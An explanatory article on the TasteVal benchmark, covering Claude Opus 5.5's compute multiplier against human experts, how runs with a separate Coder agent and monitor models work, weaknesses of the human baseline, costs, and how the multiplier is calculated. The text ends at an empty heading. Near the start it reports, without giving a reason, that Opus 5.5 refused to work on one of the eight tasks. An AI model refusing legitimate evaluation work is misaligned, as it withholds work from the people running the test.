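# Claude Opus 5.5 and the human expert baseline on the TasteVal benchmark

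## The October 2026 result and the ideas needed to read it

TasteVal is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, that measures how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and draws conclusions from their results. P-Zero Research published it in October 2026, with results for 20 AI models and a comparison with 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, ranked first. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives it a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at roughly one thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt.

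The multiplier means that, averaged over the tasks, Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human attempt with less than half the experimental computing. A result that took the expert 40 hours on a chip would take the model about 17. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, cited the figure in issue 476 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, when he wrote that full recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors) now looked more likely to become possible in 2027.

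The result covers only part of AI research. P-Zero gave every contestant, human or machine, a problem that someone else had already chosen, so the benchmark did not test the ability to find a problem worth working on. The benchmark has eight problems, but the figure for Opus 5.5 is based on seven because the model refused to work on the eighth.

### The people behind the test, and the model

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn led the whole project and built the tasks themselves. They had tried to measure something similar in 2024, when both were at OpenAI and shared first authorship of MLE-bench with five others. MLE-bench tests whether AI systems can do everyday machine learning engineering (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024). Its shortcomings explain much of TasteVal's design.

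Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization formerly named Open Philanthropy, funded TasteVal. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supported the design. The group maintains a mathematical model of when AI will overtake people, and the model's forecasts depend heavily on how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Forecasters had so far estimated that rate by expert judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted a score in units of computing so that forecasters could use it directly in such a model.

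Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model matches Claude Fable 5.1, which belongs to a higher tier of Claude models, on most kinds of work and costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the company called it its most powerful model to date. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanies the release, Opus 5.5 is far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers.

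Within a few weeks, the same model had beaten human experts at directing experiments, and its maker had judged it nowhere near able to replace human researchers. These two findings are consistent if directing experiments on a given problem is only part of a researcher's job, though it is harder to say how large a part.

### Research as a loop of experiments

Much of AI research is trial and error. Nobody can calculate in advance how well a new way of preparing training data will work, so a researcher guesses, trains a model, measures how well it performs, and uses the result to make the next guess.

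An example task that Jaffe and Sherburn published but left out of the benchmark illustrates the loop. The researcher has about five billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million of them to train a small language model. The model is scored on how well it predicts clean text in all nine languages, with each language counting equally. The pool contains about 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only about 12 million of Zulu.

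A sensible first experiment gives every language the same share, about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering. This takes more than four passes through the whole Zulu pool. Training produces nine error scores, one per language, which the researcher then has to interpret. Repetition may have hurt the Zulu score. Or the main problem may be that the raw pages are full of menus and cookie notices, in which case cleaning the text would help more than changing the shares. Testing either idea takes another training run, and if one run changes both the shares and the cleaning, the researcher may not be able to tell which change mattered.

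Each turn of this loop uses time on expensive chips. The model in the example is tiny by current standards, but even small models can require a lot of computing when there are many experiments. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by AI models to improve the training procedure of a small language model. A single attempt ran for up to eight days on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or 1,536 chip hours. Experiments are far larger at the companies that build the most capable models. A company can buy more chips, but it has a fixed number at any given moment, so when one experiment is using some of them, other experiments have to wait.

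One can therefore express the value of the choice of experiments in terms of hardware. A researcher who reaches the same result in half the chip time helps the project roughly as much as chips twice as fast would. Jaffe and Sherburn base their whole measure on that equivalence.

They divide the work of AI research into implementation and research taste. *Implementation* is writing the code, debugging it and getting the experiment to run. *Research taste* is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. In the nine-language example, writing a program that strips cookie notices out of five billion tokens is implementation, while suspecting that the notices matter and thinking of a cheap way to find out is taste. TasteVal covers *experimental taste*, the part of taste that remains once somebody has chosen the problem.

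The distinction matters partly because there is little reason to expect AI systems to be equally good at both halves. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* observes that software engineering is a large part of AI research. It is also the part for which developers have had plenty of tests for years. A system could therefore do much of a researcher's daily work and still have poor ideas about what to try next.

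### What earlier tests mixed together

MLE-bench mixes the two halves. It consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. An AI agent (a language model together with the software that lets it run commands) receives a contest's description and data, then has up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics chip to produce a file of predictions. Chan and colleagues counted how often that file would have earned at least a bronze medal against the people who entered the original contest. The best agent at the time, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 16.9% of contests.

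Poor judgment about machine learning surely explains some of the other 83%, but agents failed for other reasons too. OpenAI's GPT-4o, in its best set-up, submitted a valid file in only 54.9% of attempts, although it had a tool to check whether the file was valid. Some agents ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended the attempt early. Others quit, occasionally within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full day.

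The software around the model made an even bigger difference. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of contests inside AIDE, a program written specifically for Kaggle contests, and in 0.8% inside a more general one. The model was the same in both cases, so a difference in research taste can't explain the gap. Good scores are just as ambiguous, because an agent that writes fast, reliable code can fit more experiments into its 24 hours and win with ordinary ideas. *FML-bench* (2025) similarly argues that MLE-bench's emphasis on data pipelines and submission format may draw attention away from the understanding of machine learning itself.

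RE-Bench, another test from 2024, was closer to the work of AI companies. It gave agents tasks from AI research and development and compared them with human experts. But it was also an end-to-end test, in which the same agent had the ideas and wrote the code, so Jaffe and Sherburn class it with MLE-bench. When an agent's score on such a test goes up, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model has become a better scientist or a better programmer.

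Other researchers had tried to test judgment by itself, mostly with past work, for instance by having a model rank papers whose merits are already known. TASTE, a similarly named benchmark from Anthropic, instead uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checks whether a model prefers the same one as experienced researchers do. Human researchers agree with its answers only about 77% of the time. A larger problem is that TASTE treats the experts' preference as correct regardless of how the research would have turned out, so a model could do well by sharing the field's prejudices.

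*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counted existing benchmarks among the evidence that was insufficient for tracking the automation of AI research. TasteVal fills part of this gap by removing programming from the test. Each model or human expert describes an experiment in words, and the same separate AI agent writes and runs the code for all of them. The experiments' actual results determine who was right.

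### Hidden data, chip time and uncertainty

Understanding any TasteVal score requires a few technical ideas, one of which is the division of data into three parts. A model learns from the *training* data. The researcher then compares different attempts on the *validation* data and picks the one that looks best. The *test* data stay hidden until the end and supply the final score.

The third set is needed because choosing among attempts is itself a way of fitting the data. Suppose a researcher tries thirty equally good variants. Their validation scores will still differ a little by chance, and the researcher will keep the variant with the highest score, which is partly luck that does not carry over to fresh data. Chan and colleagues met this problem on Kaggle, where contestants can see their position on a public leaderboard during a contest. Some submissions were overfitted to the public scores,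 so MLE-bench ranks its agents against the private leaderboard instead. In TasteVal, contestants see validation scores throughout, but only the hidden test score of the submission they mark as final counts.

TasteVal measures computing in *GPU hours*. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip used for nearly all AI training, and one GPU hour here is an hour of active use of a single Nvidia H100. Each attempt at a task has a budget of 40 GPU hours. Time counts whenever Nvidia's monitoring program reports any activity on the chip, so an experiment that uses a tenth of the chip's capacity uses up the budget as fast as one that uses all of it. Scoring a submission also counts, but thinking does not. A human expert can consider the next step overnight, and a model can write out pages of reasoning, without using any of the 40 hours, though there is a separate limit of 120 hours of elapsed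 time.

The compute multiplier therefore leaves out the computing used to run Opus 5.5 itself. A model could in principle save GPU hours on experiments by using a great many on reasoning. The cost comparison accounts for this by including the cost of the model's own reasoning, and Opus 5.5 was far cheaper than the experts on that measure too.

The multiplier of 2.3 is an average over a handful of tasks and a few attempts at each, so a different handful would have given a different number. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate how different it might have been with a method called the *bootstrap*. They draw tasks at random from the ones they have, allowing repeats, so some tasks turn up more than once and others not at all. They do the same with the attempts within each task, then recalculate the multiplier. They repeat this 1,000 times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the resulting multipliers,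 from 1.15 to 4.37.

On this scale, 1 means a tie with the best human attempts. The whole interval is above 1, which is decent evidence that Opus 5.5 was ahead on tasks of this kind, but the size of its lead is much less clear. At the bottom of the interval, the model uses about 13% fewer GPU hours than the experts, a difference few people would notice in practice. At the top, it uses about 77% fewer. The interval looks lopsided around 2.3 only because the multiplier is a ratio. Halving 2.3 gives the lower end exactly, and doubling it gives 4.6, which is close to the upper end.

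The interval describes the average across tasks, so on any one problem Opus 5.5 may have done much better than 4.37 or much worse than 1.15.

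## How a TasteVal run works

A *run* is one complete attempt at a TasteVal task. The *Researcher*, the model or human under test, proposes experiments and reads reports on them but writes no experiment code. The *Coder*, an AI agent, implements and runs every experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, with the same settings. It isn't told whether its instructions come from a human or a model.

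This arrangement works only if the Coder can reliably turn a paragraph of English into a working experiment. Otherwise a Researcher's score would depend on which of its ideas the Coder could implement. There is some evidence that current models can do this. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built an automated executor for ideas about training language models, and it implemented a large fraction of what leading models proposed. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, a study from the same month as TasteVal, gave the proposals of six models to two fixed executors. Of 415 proposed experiments, 412 ran without error and returned a number. This suggests that implementation is no longer the main obstacle, though it doesn't prove that the code was right.

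### One experiment from start to finish

In the nine-language task, for example, the Researcher starts with a written task description, the training and validation data, web search, and a command line for reading files and keeping notes. The environment blocks Python and other commands that would let the Researcher run experiments itself.

Most of the task is fixed. The language model has 33.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and nobody may change its design or the training script. The Researcher controls which 500 million tokens the model trains on, their order, and some training settings such as the learning rate. It may delete words or whole lines from a page but may not translate or rewrite anything. It may use another AI model to grade pages, but not to write new ones.

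The score is based on the probability *p* that the trained model gives to each correct next token in the held-out text. The loss for each language is the average of −ln *p* over all its tokens, and the score is the unweighted mean of the nine losses. A lower score is better. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 5%.

The first experiment that Jaffe and Sherburn show for this task splits the data equally between languages, with no filtering. Its description is a single paragraph with no code. The Coder should fill each language's share with whole documents in the order they appear in the pool. When a language runs out, as both Basque and Zulu do, the Coder should start again from the top of that pool. It should then shuffle the documents with a fixed random seed and leave every training setting at its default. The description also lists what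 the Researcher wants to know afterwards, including the loss for each language and how often each pool repeated.

Before the Coder sees the description, an *experiment monitor* reads it. The monitor is another instance of Opus 4.8, and it rejects a description for any of four reasons:

- It contains code or other low-level implementation details.
- It tells the Coder where to put its files.
- It leaves so much open that the Coder would have to make research decisions.
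- Carrying it out would reveal test data to the Researcher.

A request to "use a sensible mix of languages" would presumably fail on the third ground, since choosing the mix is the point of the task. A rejected request uses no GPU hours, and the Researcher gets the monitor's reasons and can try again. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the monitor's decisions with their own on 30 experiments from preliminary runs and found no disagreements, but 30 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

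The balanced selection passes. The Coder writes a program that assembles the 500 million tokens, then runs the fixed training script on a single H100. If the description turns out to be incomplete or impossible, the Coder must mark the experiment as failed and explain why. It mustn't fill a significant gap itself or try a variant that looks promising. If it removed the cookie notices on its own initiative, it would improve the score of whoever it was working for, and that score would partly reflect the Coder's taste.

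While the experiment runs, the Researcher can watch the training and validation curves live and cancel the experiment if they look bad. But it can't see the Coder's code or working log. Hours may pass with nothing on the curves, and the Researcher then can't tell whether a step is slow or stuck.

In this situation, the Researcher can send a written question to another Opus 4.8 agent, the *Liaison*, which answers from a snapshot of the Coder's recent activity, usually within about 15 seconds. The Liaison has no memory of earlier questions and can't pass messages to the Coder, so the Researcher can't use it to steer a running experiment. It also has instructions not to reveal code or test scores or give research advice. Models asked it at least one question in 69% of their runs. All the human experts used it, and far more heavily than the models did.

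When training finishes, the Coder scores the new model on the validation and test data, using a script that it can run but not alter. This gives the Coder access to the hidden test set. The Researcher has no such access and must not see the test score, so the server removes the score from its replies. A *report monitor*, again Opus 4.8, checks the Coder's written report for test scores and sends the report back if it finds any.

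The same monitor checks the Coder's reports for research judgment. The Coder may describe bugs that it found and fixed, but it may not explain results or suggest next steps. For example, it could write "The Zulu loss is 4.1" but not "the Zulu loss is high because the text repeats." The monitor reads only the report's main text, not its images or attachments, so it could miss a hint in a chart.

The Researcher now has nine validation losses and a loss curve, and must decide what to do next. Besides training runs, it can request analyses such as a count of duplicate pages or a breakdown of the Zulu documents, which also count as experiments. It works on one experiment at a time. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run on average, or one for every 1.7 GPU hours of the budget.

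### What the budget makes scarce

Each run is limited to 40 GPU hours and 120 hours of elapsed time, but the GPU limit is nearly always the one that constrains a run. The median model run lasted 48 hours, and only 1.3% of model runs reached the 120-hour limit. The rules require the Researcher to keep working until it has used up the GPU budget, so it can't stop early with a good score.

Rough arithmetic on the nine-language task shows why the Researcher's choice of experiments matters under this budget. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a training run needs around 10<sup>17</sup> operations. Reading text with a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. Grading every page in the five-billion-token pool with a 600-million-parameter model would therefore take about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, as many as sixty training runs.

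A good Researcher might first have the model grade only a small sample, to find out whether filtering helps at all. Or it might ask for simple rules, such as deleting any line that recurs on thousands of pages. These rules run on an ordinary processor, so they use no GPU hours. A Researcher who knows which methods use few GPU hours therefore has an advantage under this budget.

At any point, the Researcher can mark one result as its *official submission*, the one whose test score counts. If it marks none, the submission with the best validation score counts. Opus 5.5 marked one in every run. GPT-4o did so in only 2% of its runs, so nearly all of its results were selected by validation score. Submissions that break the task's rules don't count. The Coder saves its code and notes in a separate folder so that reviewers can check for violations.

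### Eight secret tasks

The benchmark's eight tasks are secret, unlike the nine-language example. Jaffe and Sherburn describe them as novel, challenging, open-ended and representative of AI research at the leading companies. They also designed the tasks so that one H100 is enough for development and scoring is quick and consistent, typically taking under ten minutes for the validation and test data together. These two requirements tend to make the tasks less representative, because the companies' own experiments are far larger and harder to score.

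Each task had to pass three checks. The first compared the written specification with the criteria before anyone built the task. For the second, Jaffe and Sherburn had AI agents attempt the task and checked the results for technical faults, broken rules and scores that were higher or lower than the work deserved. They also looked for saturation, which occurs when agents already do so well that the task can't separate a good Researcher from a very good one. In the third check, a person tried to cheat the scoring code and then solved the task honestly. A task that failed was revised or discarded. Tasks that passed became final after human experts had attempted them.

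The main reason to keep the tasks secret is that AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of web text, which could end up including a published task. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites a well-known set of mathematics problems that researchers rebuilt with fresh questions. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, a sign that they had partly learned the original set. The survey also warns that an agent with web access can look up an answer during the test. That risk applies to TasteVal because the Researcher and the Coder are both online. If someone had posted a good solution to one of the eight tasks, they could find it with a search and wouldn't need taste.

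The tasks aren't completely secret, though. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) proposes treating a test as leaked once anyone has sent it over a network. By that strict standard, TasteVal leaked during its first evaluation, because testing a commercial model means sending the task to its developer's servers. The Coder is a Claude model, so the task text presumably went to Anthropic in every run, even when another company's model was being tested. This isn't evidence that Anthropic or anyone else trained on the tasks. The exposure matters more for future models than for those in the October results.

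*Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes one technical way to close that gap, a system that loads a model and a set of private questions into encrypted hardware so that the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the model. The system adds less than 5% to the computation required. A TasteVal run would probably be harder to seal this way than a list of questions, because it lasts for days and includes web searches.

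Because the tasks are secret, outsiders can't check them. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is also largely hidden. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. According to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), Epoch AI also did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation until after OpenAI had announced its own results on it.

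TasteVal is less exposed to the first kind of error because its scores are measurements, such as loss on held-out text, and don't depend on an answer key that could be wrong. But a task could still have a loophole in its rules or a scoring method that happens to favour one style of solution, and three internal checks by a small team may not catch that. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that private tests give authority to the curator, who alone controls access and scoring. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote TasteVal's tasks, set the rules and reported the results.

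Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a compromise in which organisers keep the problems sealed until every model has a score, then publish everything. That would suit a one-off contest, but Jaffe and Sherburn want to run the same eight tasks on future models to see how fast the multiplier grows, and they couldn't do that if the tasks were public. They could still adopt a smaller part of the proposal and publish a digital fingerprint of the task files, so that outsiders could later confirm that nobody had changed them.

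Kanke didn't need lasting secrecy because he used new material. His study asked models to propose experiments based on seven papers that had appeared only weeks earlier. He then released all 415 proposals with their outcomes for anyone to check, so his results are so far easier to verify than TasteVal's. But the quality of those experiments rests on the opinions of three AI auditors, whereas a TasteVal score is a number that the Researcher either improved or didn't.

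### Whether the split hides ability

Separating the Researcher from the Coder may make models look worse than they are. People who run their own experiments notice things they never thought to ask about, such as a page of garbled text in the training data or a loss that jumps halfway through. A Researcher in TasteVal learns about these only if they show up in the curves or the report, or if it asks the Liaison the right question.

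*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a general version of this argument. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context available to a single agent, and *M* the message one agent passes to another. Since *M* is made from *C* alone, it can't contain any information about *Y* that *C* lacks, so *I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)*, where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Here *C* would be the Coder's full record of an experiment, and *M* would be the report.

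The inequality guarantees that an ideal reader would do at least as well with the full record as with the report, but it doesn't establish how much the report loses. Real models aren't ideal readers, and one that would struggle to follow thousands of lines of logs may do better with a short summary. In practice, dividing work among agents tends to reduce performance only slightly. *PACE* (2026) pooled many comparisons between single agents and groups of agents, and in the 114 that controlled for the amount of reasoning, the groups scored only 0.012 lower on average.

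Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect on TasteVal directly by giving both roles to a single Opus 4.8 agent. The agent wrote its own code, ran it on the H100 and read its own logs, with the same budgets as before and the test score still hidden. It made six attempts at each of the eight tasks. They compared its results with those of Opus 4.8 as a Researcher directing the usual Coder.

| Opus 4.8 | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Average API cost per run |
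|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with separate Coder | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | $190 |
| Single agent in both roles | 0.80 | 0.38–1.80 | $101 |

On these figures, the split did no harm. The ratio between the two multipliers is more informative, at 1.05 with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67. It is less uncertain than either multiplier alone, probably because both versions faced the same tasks and some of the luck cancels out. At the lower end of the interval, the split would reduce Opus 4.8's measured efficiency by nearly a third, and at the upper end it would increase it by two thirds. A huge effect is therefore unlikely, but a handicap of 20% or 30% remains quite possible.

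The comparison wasn't perfectly even either. The single agent did everything at the model's maximum reasoning effort, while the regular Coder works at a lower setting. The single agent also had no experiment monitor, so Jaffe and Sherburn checked its runs for rule violations afterwards. They found one submission that broke the rules among the 48 runs and used the last clean submission instead.

The two versions reached similar scores in different ways. The single agent did about three times as many training runs in the same GPU time, so its runs must have been much shorter on average. But it scored its work only about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to pursue improvements on the validation data that were only noise. Having to write out each experiment for another agent may make the Researcher more disciplined, which would offset part of what it loses by not seeing the code.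 Using separate agents accounts for nearly half of the $190 cost, and the single agent gets about the same result for $101.

The test also covers only Opus 4.8, which in the split version was giving instructions to a copy of itself. Opus 5.5 has to rely on code from an older model, which could hold it back more than the split held back Opus 4.8. A model from OpenAI has to communicate with a Coder, two monitors and a Liaison that all come from Anthropic. If Claude models work better with other Claude models, the set-up favours them, and only single-agent runs with models from several companies would show by how much.

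## The human experts and the cost of an attempt

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience directly related to the task they would attempt. The experts had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford, among other places. Each of the eight tasks was attempted by at least two experts, and by three on average.

Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and wrote a short literature review. They had only a high-level summary of the problem at that stage, so they couldn't plan their experiments in detail. They then worked with the same Coder and budgets as the models. They weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

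The median expert worked for 67 hours, and nobody ran out of time. That is long for this kind of test; the experts in RE-Bench had eight hours. The time limit was five days, and if that meant calendar days, the median expert worked more than 13 hours a day. It seems likelier that the limit counted only working time, or that the 67 hours include time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

The experts' research ability is harder to judge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires a report with a human baseline to state at least the number of participants and their qualifications. Ideally, the report also explains how the evaluators recruited them. The standard doesn't apply to TasteVal, but it's a useful checklist. Jaffe and Sherburn state how many experts took part and describe them in general terms, but don't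 break the group down by employer or seniority or explain how they recruited the experts. Their description would fit both a doctoral student who had just interned at Google DeepMind and a former team leader there.

### The best of a few attempts

The expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task. Since each expert made one attempt, the baseline combines the work of eight people and leaves out the other sixteen. A model's figure is the average of all six of its runs at each task.

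This biases the comparison against the model. If a model were exactly as good as the experts, and its results varied in the same way as theirs, a single run on a task that three experts attempted would beat all three only one time in four. Its average would therefore probably fall short of the baseline. Opus 5.5 still beat the baseline, so its lead over a typical expert is presumably even larger.

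But the best of three people isn't the best in the field. Jaffe and Sherburn found a large variance in human performance, so the baseline depends a good deal on who took part. If experts' results followed a normal distribution, the best of three would on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten would be 1.54 above it. Recruiting ten people per task would then have raised the baseline by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, which could be a lot when the spread is wide. *STREAM (ChemBio)* contains a general warning that small samples make human baselines noisy. The published interval around the multiplier of 2.3 doesn't cover this source of error, because the calculation treats the experts' results as fixed.

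### What may have held the experts back

The experts found it harder than the models did to describe experiments for the Coder. In the best human attempts, the experiment monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per run, against 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts also proposed about twice as many experiments, 49 per run, but this explains only part of the gap, because the monitor rejected about 12% of their proposals and about 2% of the model's.

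Three quarters of the rejected human proposals left too much unspecified. Another 10% were unfinished descriptions submitted by accident, and 9% gave too much implementation detail. These are mostly failures of communication and are weak evidence of anyone's research taste. People who write their own code settle dozens of small choices as they write it, and they may never have had to put those choices into words. Opus 5.5 didn't have that habit, and it was writing for another Claude model.

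Across all the human runs, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten. Some of that drop may be because late experiments are often small variations on earlier ones and are easier to specify. But many experts also seem to have been learning how to direct the Coder during the scored attempt. A practice task beforehand would have removed most of this problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn reply that a rejected proposal uses no GPU hours, so they don't see the rejections as clear evidence that their set-up held the experts back. They're right about the GPU hours, and no expert reached the time limit, so an expert could rewrite and resend a proposal without losing anything that affected the score.

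An expert who often writes descriptions too vague to pass the monitor probably writes others that are only just precise enough. The Coder may then build something slightly different from what the expert had in mind, and that experiment, unlike a rejected description, uses GPU hours. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

The experts' use of the Liaison also suggests that they missed being able to see the work. They asked it a median of 28 questions per run, while the models that used it asked a median of 4. Working through a separate Coder didn't measurably harm Opus 4.8's performance, but it could have done more harm to experts who are used to reading their own logs. Testing this would require letting some of them write their own code.

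The experts were not allowed to use AI assistance. Otherwise, an expert could have pasted the task description into a chatbot, and the baseline would have partly measured the chatbot's ability. But many researchers now routinely use AI models to search the literature, criticise a plan or look for patterns in results, so the ban made the experts' working conditions a little less like those of researchers in 2026.

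TasteVal compares Opus 5.5 working alone with experts working without it. It didn't test an expert and Opus 5.5 working together. Such a pair might beat either of them alone, or the expert might add nothing. Testing the pair would be more useful to a company deciding how its researchers should spend their time.

For these handicaps to explain all of Opus 5.5's lead at the central estimate of 2.3, the experts would have to have lost more than half of their GPU hours to them. That seems like a lot for people who got nearly nine in ten of their proposals past the monitor. At the bottom of the interval, 1.15, a loss of 13% would be enough, which is easy to believe.

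### Where the one thirtieth comes from

An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert, or about 32 times as much. For both, Jaffe and Sherburn counted the fees for all the AI agents involved and GPU time at $2.50 an hour. For the experts, they added salary at $119 an hour, which is about $250,000 a year full-time.

Each total includes $100 for chip time (40 GPU hours at $2.50 an hour). The other $182 for Opus 5.5 is AI fees. About $8,000 of the remaining $9,023 for an expert is salary, for 67 hours at $119 an hour. The rest presumably covers the Coder and the other agents, plus the extra hours of experts who worked much longer than the median.

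The human total could reasonably be higher or lower. If it leaves out the paid reading, an expert cost between $476 and $1,904 more, and many researchers at the leading AI companies earn far more than $119 an hour. But an employee can do other work while an experiment runs, so if the 67 hours include waiting, the attempt took up fewer than 67 hours of the expert's time. Even if the experts had needed half as many hours, a human run would still have cost about 16 times as much as a run by Opus 5.5.

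The model's side of the ratio depends on token prices. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists them as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% below the prices for Opus 5. Anthropic advertises a larger saving, 40%, because the new model also uses fewer tokens.

Much of an agent's bill comes from reading the same text repeatedly. At every step, the model rereads the whole conversation so far, which in TasteVal can reach 200,000 tokens. At full price, a step of that length would cost 80 cents. With *prompt caching*, the provider stores the text the model has already processed and charges much less to use it again. Franzen reports a price of 20 cents per million stored tokens, which lowers the cost of that step to 4 cents.

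In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change to use caching better, which cut the Researcher's fees about fivefold without affecting its measured performance. Ordinary engineering could therefore make model runs a good deal cheaper still, but there is no obvious way to reduce the cost of an expert's 67 hours by as much.

### Whole attempts and equal scores

The figure of one thirtieth compares the cost of whole attempts, not the cost of reaching the same score, which a buyer would normally want to know. No Researcher may stop early, so Opus 5.5 had to keep spending after it had caught up with the expert.

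By a rough calculation, Opus 5.5 catches up with the expert after about 17 GPU hours. If its AI fees build up evenly over the run, the attempt has cost about $123 by then, or about 1/74 of the cost of an average human attempt. But this calculation applies the average multiplier to every task, and where a run never matched the expert, the cost of an equal score is unknown.

The human cost also needs adjusting, because the figure is for an average expert, while the score that Opus 5.5 had to beat came from the best one. Nobody knew in advance which expert would do best, so getting the baseline score on a typical task meant paying for about three attempts, or roughly $27,000.

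Jaffe and Sherburn come closer to a proper comparison by plotting score against money spent for four of the tasks. At low budgets an AI agent often gets further than a person, but the person may overtake it as spending rises. The agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which that happens. On these four tasks, Opus 5.5's median result was consistently better than the best expert's, at lower cost. No expert overtook the model within the budgets tested, so it had no measurable horizon. This is better evidence of value for money than the ratio of two averages, though it covers only half of the benchmark.

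For the cost of one human attempt, a company could run 32 attempts with Opus 5.5 and keep the one with the best validation score. Jaffe and Sherburn think that spending as much on the models as on the experts could significantly improve the models' results.

There is some evidence from an older model, Opus 5.0, which had to keep thinking between experiments until it had either written 200,000 tokens or received its result. This raised the total cost by 53% and made the model 1.38 times as efficient with GPU hours. But the interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

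### When the experiments cost more

Opus 5.5 looks much cheaper than the human experts partly because TasteVal's experiments cost little to run. Chip time accounts for only about 1% of the cost of a human attempt, and the rest is mostly salary. At a company that trains large models, chip time can be a much larger share.

If the GPU time for one attempt cost *G* dollars and all other costs stayed the same, an expert's attempt would cost (9,023 + *G*) / (182 + *G*) times as much as the model's.

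| GPU time per attempt | Opus 5.5 | Human expert | Expert's cost relative to the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (as in TasteVal) | $282 | $9,123 | 32.4 |
| $1,000 | $1,182 | $10,023 | 8.5 |
| $10,000 | $10,182 | $19,023 | 1.87 |
| $100,000 | $100,182 | $109,023 | 1.09 |

Only the top row shows real costs. The other rows are illustrative. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $100,000 pays for 1,000 chips for 40 hours. At that level of spending, an expert's attempt costs only 9% more than the model's. In practice the other costs would rise too, because larger experiments tend to take longer and need more people to look after them.

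The model's cost advantage is $8,841 per attempt in every row, but it becomes small relative to the chip bill as that bill grows. For expensive experiments, the compute multiplier therefore matters far more than the difference between a salary and an AI subscription. If Opus 5.5 could still match an expert with less than half the GPU time, it would save about $57,000 on a $100,000 attempt. That is a big assumption, since every experiment in TasteVal ran on a single chip.

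## How the compute multiplier is calculated

The compute multiplier is the number of GPU hours the expert baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the number the model needs to reach the same score. The claim that Opus 5.5 needs less than half an expert's GPU time is based on this multiplier. Before TasteVal, *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) described research taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn turned that description into a rule for comparing two runs, though it gives odd results in some cases.

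### Comparing two runs

Each run's curve plots the test score of its selected submission against the GPU hours used so far. The selected submission is the one with the best validation score until the Researcher produces the submission it will later mark as official. The curve sometimes dips because a new submission can score higher on the validation data but lower on the test data than the one it replaces.

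Two runs rarely end at the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare them as follows:

1. Take the final score of the weaker run as the point of comparison.
2. Charge the weaker run its whole budget of 40 GPU hours.
3. Charge the stronger run the GPU hours it had used when it first reached that score.

The multiplier is the hours the expert took to reach the weaker run's final score, divided by the hours the model took. Both runs reached that score, so the multiplier can always be calculated. A fixed target wouldn't guarantee this. For example, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, describes a measure of the least an agent must spend to reach a set score, which has no finite value if the agent never reaches that score.

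Suppose the naive baseline, a deliberately weak solution, scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1. A model passes 1 after 20 GPU hours and finishes at 1.5. Because the expert's final score is lower than the model's, the calculation counts 40 GPU hours for the expert and 20 for the model, which gives a multiplier of 40/20 = 2.

Now suppose another model finishes at 0.6, a score the expert reached after 10 hours. Here the calculation counts all 40 hours of the model's run, so the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25, even if the model reached 0.6 after 12 hours and made no progress in the other 28.

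If idle hours weren't counted, the multiplier would be too high for a model that stops improving early. Suppose the model and the expert get the same poor score in the first hour, then the model never improves while the expert goes on to do far better. Counting one hour for each would make them tie. Counting the model's full 40-hour budget gives it a multiplier of 1/40, or 0.025, which reflects the difference in their performance much better.

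### When two runs almost tie

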